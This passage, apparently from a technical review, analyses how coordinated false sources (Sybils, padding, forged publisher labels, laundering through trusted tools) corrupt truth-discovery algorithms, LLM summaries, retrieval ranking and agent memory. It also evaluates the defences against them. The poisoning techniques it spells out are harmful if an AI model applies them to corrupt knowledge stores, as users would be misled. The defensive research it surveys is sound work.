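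The formula also overstates how safe the algorithms were on well-covered books. For about one book in ten, 18 or more shops gave the correct author in the same form, so according to the formula ten Sybils should not have been enough to change the result. Yet TruthFinder got only one book right and ACCU six. The Sybils may have gained trust on thinly covered books, which then gave them more weight on the others.

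### When the loop beats a plain vote

The second test used crowdsourced labels from 85 paid workers, who had sorted 1,000 items into two categories, with about 20 labels per item. The Sybils gave every item the wrong label. The table shows the share of items that each algorithm labelled correctly.

| Sybils per item | CRH | CATD | ACCU | TruthFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.964 | 0.905 |
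| 3 | 0.951 | 0.953 | 0.997 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.557 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.494 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.482 |

With up to five Sybils, the truth-discovery methods CRH, CATD and ACCU beat a plain majority vote by 4 to 26 percentage points. With ten, CATD and ACCU did 29 points worse than the vote.

ACCU's perfect score with five Sybils is probably an artefact of the attack. When there are only two labels, a source that is always wrong reveals the right one, and ACCU can count its votes in reverse. Once the Sybils were in the lead, ACCU reversed the honest workers' votes instead and got every item wrong. Sybils that gave some correct labels would probably produce less extreme results in both directions.

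The formula predicted a collapse at 14 to 20 Sybils, because the median item had 14 correct labels. CRH did collapse somewhere between 10 and 20, but CATD and ACCU had already fallen to zero at 10, probably because some workers had also chosen the attacker's label. If 14 of 20 workers chose the correct label, the other six chose the attacker's, so nine Sybils would be enough to outvote the correct label 15 to 14. The correct answer's lead over the runner-up is therefore a better guide than its total support, as it was for the voting certificates.

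The attack works on numbers as well as names and labels. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) shows that, when workers report numbers, an attacker who injects workers and chooses their values to maximise the error can make truth-discovery estimates substantially worse.

The bookshop and labelling tests also left out copy detection, one of ACCU's original defences, and the researchers acknowledge that including it might shift the threshold. In every round, the original ACCU of 2009 estimates which sources copy from which. Later work often uses the same name for the simpler version that treats all sources as independent.

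### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Independent sources often give the same correct answer because there is only one, but they rarely make the same mistake because many are possible. Dong and colleagues therefore treat shared false answers as the main evidence of copying.

Suppose an independent answer is false with probability *ε*, and each question has *n* equally likely false answers. Two independent sources then give the same false answer with probability

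*ε*²/*n*

If one of them is a copier that copies each answer with probability *c*, the probability is

*cε* + (1 − *c*)*ε*²/*n*

With *ε* = 0.2, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.004 and 0.161, so one shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. A shared correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by five.

The algorithm then weights each additional vote for an answer by the probability that the source didn't copy it from a supporter already counted. We can apply this to the three engineers and four Sybils, assuming a prior probability of 10% that any two sources are dependent.

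| | If PostgreSQL is correct | If MongoDB is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two engineers are dependent | 2% | 39% |
| Chance that two Sybils are dependent | 82% | 12% |
| Votes for PostgreSQL | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Votes for MongoDB | 1.5 | 3.5 |

In the first column, copy detection defeats the attack. The Sybils share a mistake, so four of them count for 1.5 votes, and adding more would never raise their total above about 1.53. In the second column, the engineers seem to share a mistake instead, and MongoDB wins. Both columns are self-consistent, so the algorithm could settle on either, depending on which answer it starts from.

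Dong and colleagues warn that a source with many copies can dominate the first round, after which the copies seem to share only true answers. Their algorithm therefore estimates copying before it chooses any answers, and allows that each shared answer may be true or false.

This worked in the earlier example of the researchers' employers, in which two of the five sources were copiers. For one researcher, two honest sources supported the correct employer against three dependent ones, and that employer won the first round by only 1.30 votes to 1.24. The lead then grew to 1.85 votes to 1.25 as the estimated chance that the two honest sources were dependent fell from 87% to 18%. Copy detection alone found four of the five correct employers. The full ACCU, which also estimates accuracy, found all five, whereas TruthFinder accepted every answer from the source that the others had copied.

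This protection can fail in at least two ways. If Sybils each make only one claim, their single shared answer is the only evidence linking them, and those that make more claims can hide their connection by giving different answers to unimportant questions. Honest sources can also look like copiers if they share a common mistake, such as listing someone's former employer as the current one. Dong and colleagues propose an extension that treats a shared false answer as weaker evidence of copying when that answer is common.

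### Estimating trust across the web

Copy detection compares sources in pairs, so ten thousand sources require about 50 million comparisons. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied the truth-discovery loop to 2.8 billion facts that Google's software had extracted from the web. It left out copy detection because nobody had scaled it to billions of sources.

Knowledge-Based Trust's main improvement is to estimate separately whether a page states a fact and whether that fact is true. This matters because the software that reads facts from web pages makes more mistakes than the pages do, and a simple loop attributes those mistakes to the pages. In one example, four pages gave Barack Obama's nationality as American, two gave it as Kenyan and two didn't mention it. Five extraction programs read the pages and produced twelve results for each country, so a loop that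 treats every combination of page and program as a source produces a tie.

The method produced scores for 5.6 million websites. The researchers checked 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of importance. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. A site's record of accuracy therefore adds information that its popularity doesn't provide.

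None of this tested the method against a coalition. Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because they contained too few substantive facts. One was a site about Hindi films, and most of the facts extracted from it were that the films are in Hindi. An attacker could presumably earn a high score by filling a site with obvious or copied facts before adding a false one.

The loop worked much better when it started from accuracy estimates based on Freebase, a large public database of facts, instead of a default of 0.8 for every source. The mean squared error of its probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The test labels also came largely from Freebase, so the true gain may be smaller.

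### Rewarding agreement that carries information

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), a method meant to make honesty the best strategy for anyone who wants to appear in an AI-generated summary. To score a source, a language model summarises the other sources and splits the summary into individual claims, so the source being scored can't influence which claims it is checked against. The model then records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.

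The score compares two sources, *i* and *j*, and subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

agreement between *i* and *j* on the same claim − agreement between *i*'s position on one claim and *j*'s position on another

Suppose half the claims are true. Two accurate sources agree on every claim, but one's position on a claim matches the other's position on an unrelated claim only half the time, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two sources that reject everything always match, whether the claims are the same or different, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. TTS averages each source's scores with all the other sources and leaves out sources whose average is below a threshold, which was 0.06 in the experiments.

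This protects against one kind of coalition. Jiang and colleagues tested it by adding four colluding sources that contradicted every claim. A scoring rule based on majority agreement rewarded them and ranked a source containing hidden instructions above the truthful ones. TTS gave the colluding sources scores near zero and kept the correct ranking.

A padding coalition is different because its members agree on which claims to support and which to reject. If they are wrong about every claim, they agree with one another as reliably as honest sources do, and each pair of them scores 0.5. A Sybil paired with an honest source scores −0.5. The table applies the formula to three accurate engineers and a growing number of such Sybils.

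| Sybils | Each engineer's score | Each Sybil's score | Who passes the threshold of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | −0.50 | The engineers |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.25 | Nobody |
| 4 | −0.17 | 0.00 | Nobody |
| 5 | −0.21 | 0.07 | The Sybils |

### What the incentive proofs cover

The theorems in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* consider one source that changes its strategy while the others keep theirs, so the table doesn't contradict them. The first shows that, with enough claims, honest reporting is at least as good for that source as any other strategy, and strictly better than answering without regard to the facts. The second shows that honesty is strictly better than lying about a substantial share of claims. Neither theorem covers several sources changing their strategies together.

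The proofs also assume that sources don't copy one another and that the other sources are informative on average. A coalition working from a shared script breaks the first assumption, and a large enough coalition breaks the second. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates beforehand, but reworded passages can evade that filter.

An even larger gap concerns what the attacker wants. In the model, a source gains from appearing in the summary, whatever the summary says. This reasonably describes a publisher that depends on traffic, but a padding attacker benefits only if the false claim appears and gains nothing from being included for telling the truth.

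It is also hard to deter a source from lying about only a few claims. Under the paper's assumptions, a source that lies about one claim in ten loses a fifth of its expected score, which may leave it well above the threshold. The paper's bound for a finite number of claims gives only a weak guarantee here. Even with perfectly informed sources, it takes about 5,400 claims to ensure that such lying gains the source no more than a tenth of the value of being included, compared with about 220 when the source lies about half the claims.

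In practice, TTS did well with far fewer sources. Each question had seven machine-written sources, four of which were reliable. On Natural Questions, TTS raised the share of correct summaries from 25.1% to 72.3%, compared with 38.6% for keeping only the claims that most sources supported. TTS cost about seven cents per question with a small model.

However, the four reliable sources all paraphrased the same reference answer, so TTS gave high scores to several rewordings of one text. That text was true, but nothing in the scoring formula would prevent the same result for a false one. Jiang and colleagues accept this limit. They see no reason, based on agreement alone, to prefer one source over ten that agree on a different answer when the system knows nothing else about them.

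### Starting from outside knowledge

Several of these methods can use information other than agreement. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a defence that groups similar workers and then gives them questions whose answers the organiser already knows. A group of Sybils may agree perfectly and still fail those questions. A system can't put test questions to a web page, but it can compare the page's other claims with a trusted database, as Knowledge-Based Trust did with Freebase.

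Outside knowledge helps less if it only sets the starting weights. In the opening example, suppose each engineer starts at 0.9 and each Sybil at 0.2. PostgreSQL then starts with 2.7, and four Sybils give MongoDB only 0.8, so the attack fails. But fourteen Sybils give MongoDB 2.8 and win the first round. The loop then raises each Sybil's weight to 1 and lowers each engineer's to 0.8, so the engineers lose their initial advantage.

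TTS can avoid this problem because its optional reputation weights stay fixed while it scores the sources. Agreement with an established publisher then counts for more than agreement with an unknown site, however many unknown sites agree with one another. But someone has to set the weights, and those for unknown sites have to be low enough that an attacker can't make up the difference by adding more sites.

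## Does weighting sources by where they come from stop it?

Reputation weights can protect against a coalition if they stay fixed while the system scores the sources, but someone has to set them. Douceur's argument about peer-to-peer networks shows why the entries alone can't determine the weights. A computer can check whether two unfamiliar identities belong to separate parties by consulting a trusted agency, testing the identities itself, or relying on reports from other unfamiliar identities.

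A test has to require something that one party couldn't do for many identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit or storing a large file. An attacker with fifty times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as fifty participants. All identities also have to be tested at the same time, or the attacker can use the same machine to pass as any number of them in turn. Most knowledge stores can't use these tests because they take in pages over months or years.

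Vouching fails for a similar reason. If the system accepts any newcomer whom *q* existing members vouch for, an attacker who gets *q* false identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as they like.

The remaining option is a trusted agency, which may not look like one. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified each machine partly by its internet address, and so relied on the body that allocates addresses. He warns that a change made for other reasons, such as a new privacy feature for internet addresses, can remove the protection. A knowledge store that gives each website one vote similarly relies on the cost of registering domains.

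Formal certification is expensive. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring each party gets only one identity. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, and the certifying agency also has to revoke lost and stolen identities.

Traupman cites a proof that any symmetric reputation system, meaning one whose scores don't depend on which participant has which name, is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* credits Cheng and Friedman (2005) with showing that certain asymmetric systems can resist them. A truth-discovery loop that starts every source at the same weight is symmetric. Trust tiers break the symmetry because the company's configuration files start with a status that no number of web pages can acquire by agreeing with one another.

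### Capping trust by channel

Singh's agent memory, called Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with Bayes' rule. Each new entry has a reliability of

*r* = min(provenance, content)

where the provenance score depends on the channel the entry came through and the content score on how confident the wording sounds. Suppose scraped web pages have a provenance score of 0.2. A page that says "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB" might get 0.96 for its wording, but its reliability is still 0.2. Confident wording can't raise an entry above its channel's ceiling, though hesitant wording can lower it.

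Singh simulated an attack on a belief that four trusted observations had established. The false entries came through a channel with a score of 0.2. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate over 400 trials.

| Rule | 1 false entry | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust based on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
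| Provenance cap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the false entries the same trust as the genuine ones, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection comes from the channel scores rather than Bayesian updating itself. The channel's score must also stay within the 0.5 limit described earlier.

These results show what the cap does once the system knows which channels to trust. Singh assigned the scores by hand, which the paper calls an oracle, and used synthetic data. A small demonstration with a coding assistant showed the same pattern. A false web page about a move to MongoDB changed the assistant's answer when it simply retrieved its stored notes, but not when it used Nous.

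### When a true statement counts against itself

The cap also blocks honest corrections. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a score of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% without the cap to 54% with it. Accuracy with the cap was 88% when conflicting statements were sparse and 21% when the data were noisy. In the coding-assistant demonstration, Nous rejected a genuine correction that the simpler assistant accepted.

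Some loss is unavoidable, because a system that gives a channel little weight will be slow to learn from it. But the update rule can also treat a correction as evidence against itself. With two candidates, as explained earlier, an entry with a reliability below 0.5 counts against the value it names. At 0.3, it lowers that value's log-odds by 0.85. If the company has moved to MongoDB, every honest message about the move through this channel raises the probability the memory assigns to PostgreSQL. How much this contributed to the drop in Singh's test depends on how many values were competing.

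Trusted channels have the same problem when someone writes cautiously. An engineer's note such as "I think it's PostgreSQL" might score only 0.25 for wording. With two candidates, the note would then count as evidence for MongoDB, even if the engineers' channel scores 0.9.

An attacker could exploit this by padding the store with true statements. Seven web pages at 0.2 that name PostgreSQL would subtract 9.70 from its log-odds, more than the four official records add, so MongoDB would become the more probable answer. Singh didn't test this attack, but it follows from the update rule.

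The minimum contribution of zero suggested earlier would prevent this:

weight = max(0, ln(*nr*/(1 − *r*)))

where *n* is the number of false alternatives. Fifty false pages at 0.2 then add nothing when there are two candidates, so the attack in the simulation would still fail. Seven true pages also add nothing, so they can't discredit the value they name. An honest correction through a weak channel still doesn't change the answer, but it no longer strengthens the old one. The designer still has to control the number of candidates, because weak pages have a positive weight when there are many.

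### Ranking instead of adding

KNDB, the database system from *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, avoids this arithmetic by not adding evidence at all. It labels every record with one of three kinds. A measured record is a direct observation, for example from an instrument or a form. A derived record is the output of a rule applied to other records, and an inferred record comes from a statistical or language model. When two records give different values for the same fact, KNDB compares them in this order:

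1. kind, with measured above derived and derived above inferred
2. how specific the record is
3. stated confidence
4. time of arrival, with the earlier record winning

It moves to the next criterion only if the records tie on the previous one. If the configuration file is a measured record and the MongoDB pages are inferred, the file ranks above the pages, however many there are and whatever their stated confidence.

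The researchers tested the ranking on the bookshop and crowdsourcing data described earlier. In one attack, Sybils agreed on a false answer. In another, every false record had a higher stated confidence than the honest measured records. The table shows the share of items KNDB got right.

| Condition | Book authors | Crowdsourced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils, at every number tested | 0.630 | 0.927 |
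| Forged confidence, ranking by kind on | 0.630 | 0.927 |
| Forged confidence, ranking by kind off | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For the last row, the researchers changed the code so that KNDB treated all kinds as equal, and ran it with five false records per item. KNDB then resolved every conflict by confidence, which the attacker had forged.

The flat results depend on the assumption that the attacker's records are always inferred, because the ranking rule never ranks an inferred record above a measured one. The preprint's proof that no number of Sybils is enough relies on the same assumption. The experiments do confirm that the software applies the rule and that the rule picks reasonably good answers on these data. Under the Sybil attack, KNDB was more accurate on book authors than all four truth-discovery algorithms, but on the crowdsourced labels it was less accurate than CRH until there were somewhere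 between ten and twenty Sybils.

KNDB's accuracy depends on how well a record's kind matches its reliability, and in these tests the match was indirect. Nobody had measured anything about the books, so the researchers counted a bookshop's listings as measured if the shop was among the 25 with the most listings and wrote at least half its authors' names as "Last, First". For the labels, they used the 15 workers with the best scores on a separate qualification test, which is closer to evidence of reliability. The ranking also ignores how many records agree, so one mistaken measured record outranks any number of correct inferred ones.

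An attacker who knows the criteria can meet them. The preprint acknowledges that someone could answer the qualification test well, or publish many harmless book listings, and attack only after reaching the top tier. It calls this reputation farming and says that KNDB then offers no protection. One forged value could be enough at that stage, because confidence decides between two measured records of equal specificity.

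The system also has to stop users from changing the labels. An early version checked new records but let a user relabel an inferred record as measured with an ordinary update, or delete a measured record and insert a false one in its place. The researchers closed those routes and two others. A table's owner can still switch the protection off.

KNDB has drawbacks even without an attack. It scored zero on three benchmarks in which the newer value is correct, because all the records had the same kind and confidence, and KNDB keeps the earlier one in a tie. If the company replaced its configuration file with one that named MongoDB at the same confidence, KNDB would keep PostgreSQL until someone edited the old record. With eight clients writing at once, KNDB processed about 2,060 transactions per second, compared with about 7,120 for an ordinary PostgreSQL table. The difference comes partly from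 checks on each record and partly from a slow search for conflicting records.

### Using provenance to choose what the model reads

Nous and KNDB store structured facts, whereas a RAG system retrieves text, so the simplest way for it to use provenance is to include it in the relevance score. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a reliability value set by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers to 0.30 for AI-generated posts.

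On a collection of 120 health documents, ten of them misleading, weighting sources by origin raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and for two questions it rose. This is weak evidence either way, since there were only ten questions and the researchers didn't test for significance. Still, the drop in misleading documents was small even though every one of them was correctly labelled as unreliable.

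In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) explains why it is hard to find a good setting for this kind of score. He tested Aegis, his company's memory system, on 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. For each question, the attacker added three plainly worded false statements, such as a wrong number of Spotify playlists. These statements made up 1.2% of the memory and reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%. Aegis's filter caught 83% of hidden instructions in other tests, but it accepted all 360 false statements because they contained no instructions.

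Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum of similarity and channel trust. With the default weights, a trusted memory could make up for a similarity gap of up to 0.175. The attacker gained 0.32 in similarity by phrasing the false statements like the questions, so the trust term had no detectable effect.

Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust until an untrusted memory lost 0.245 points, when similarity could contribute at most 0.45. Other things being equal, an untrusted memory that matched the question perfectly would rank below a trusted one with a similarity of only 0.46:

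0.45 × 1 − 0.245 = 0.205 ≈ 0.45 × 0.46

This setting effectively bans untrusted memories whenever moderately relevant trusted ones exist. In a test where most untrusted memories were harmless but the answers came from trusted ones, it raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. When the evidence for the answers was in untrusted memories, the ranking excluded all of it for all 120 questions, and accuracy was 4%.

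In these tests, imitating the question could raise the similarity of an attacker's text by about as much as honest memories naturally differ from one another. Karunanidhi concludes that any weight that kept out the attacker would also keep out honest evidence from untrusted sources. The result comes from one system and one scoring formula, but the attacker did not try to optimise the text, so a more capable one would make choosing a weight harder.

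He proposes instead to limit how many of the top places each type of source can take, though he has not built or tested this. In the earlier retrieval example, three MongoDB web pages and two engineers' notes filled the top five. If web pages could take only one of the five places, the reader would get the highest-ranked page, both notes and both configuration files. PostgreSQL would then have four passages to MongoDB's one, without any change to the relevance scores.

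One place may still be enough for an attacker, because the first false passage caused most of the damage in Li and colleagues' controlled test. Voting on isolated answers was much more effective against one injected passage than against three, so an occupancy limit should work better with voting than with a reader that sees all the passages together. The limit also doesn't determine which web page gets the place, so an attacker's page will still displace honest pages that contain the answer if it matches the question more closely.

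### What if the attacker writes the label?

A publisher allow-list accepts only sources approved in advance. Lu and Zhang tested one on their news-based forecaster, keeping only articles from the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in the store. The table shows the results when the attacker added five false articles per question.

| Defence and claimed publisher | Average shift in forecast | Questions moved above 50% |
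|---|---|---|
| No allow-list | 0.215 | 74% |
| Allow-list, obscure publisher | −0.004 | 14% |
| Allow-list, name of an approved publisher | 0.213 | 77% |

The 14% is about what random variation between runs produces, so the list stopped the attack completely when the articles had correct publisher names. The list didn't reduce accuracy on the original store, where the Brier score was 0.248 with it and 0.250 without it. But the publisher's name was a field in the article's data, and putting a false name there restored the attack's full effect. Lu and Zhang conclude that a system needs provenance that an attacker can't forge, such as signed news feeds or verified domains.

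Authentication would not fix how publishers were chosen for this list. They were chosen by frequency, which a padding attacker can raise by producing more text. A network as prolific as Pravda might get onto such a list under its own names. KNDB's bookshop test has a similar weakness, because shops were judged reliable partly by their number of listings. A list based on editorial standards or legal accountability would be harder to enter, but someone would have to maintain it, and it would exclude small publishers that are right.

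### Laundering

A correct label on entry is not enough if the label changes later. In Singh's simulation, the attacker sent the false entries through a tool that the agent trusted. The entries took on the tool's high score, and attack success rose from 0% back to 100%. It returned to 0% when the entries kept the low score of their original source. Singh says the defence requires tracking each entry's original source, but did not build the software to do it.

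Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, identifies three ways to launder an entry:

- The agent summarises an untrusted page, and the summary looks like its own note.
- A trusted tool repeats text that the attacker supplied.
- Several untrusted entries support one another and look like independent confirmation.

The last of these is padding, used to gain trust instead of to win a vote.

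Louck's defence, TMA-NM, labels each entry with its origin when the agent stores it and passes the label on to anything the agent makes from it. If an agent reads a MongoDB page and writes "the company has moved to MongoDB" in its notes, the note is as untrusted as the page. The system treats a tool's output as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs were trusted, without trying to work out what happened inside the tool.

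Before the agent makes a payment, changes a setting or sends data, TMA-NM checks whether an untrusted entry influenced the details. If one did, either the user must approve that exact action or at least two independent trusted sources must confirm it. Web pages don't count towards the two, however many there are.

In Louck's benchmark of eight language models, laundering succeeded up to 68% of the time against earlier kinds of defence and never against TMA-NM. Louck built his own versions of the earlier defences, so the 68% may not apply to the original systems. He also used software to check every possible state of a small model of the design, with three memory slots and up to two sessions. None of the 3,270 states allowed an untrusted entry to trigger an action without the required confirmation. A further argument, partly done by hand, extends this result to memories of any size.

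Like the proof for KNDB, the guarantee assumes that every entry is labelled correctly when it arrives. An attacker who takes over one trusted tool can produce entries with a trusted label. Requiring two confirmations limits the damage only when the system has already identified that an untrusted entry was involved. The two sources must also be independent, which is easier to establish for a short list of approved tools than for the open web.

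TMA-NM also protects only actions. If a programmer asks which database the company uses, the agent may still repeat the MongoDB claim, with a note of where it came from. Louck says this reduces the risk of biased answers but doesn't remove it. The language models in earlier tests often followed repeated claims even when a more reputable source disagreed, so a provenance note may not help much unless the system also limits what reaches the reader.

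Other software can track the influence of untrusted data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, lists Fides and NeuroTaint as examples. Louck argues that Fides-style defences work within a single session and assume that the memory is clean. A padding attack on memory violates that assumption.

Louck reports that TMA-NM blocked no legitimate actions, but in the benchmark's legitimate cases, trusted sources eventually confirmed the outside information. A true correction that no trusted source has confirmed would still need the user's approval. The rule for tools also labels many results untrusted. Suppose the agent copies a server address from a web page and asks a trusted inspection tool which database runs there. The tool reads the answer directly from the server, but TMA-NM labels the result untrusted because the address came from the web. An agent that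 uses the web for most of its work could end up with few trusted notes of its own, and its users could have many requests to approve.
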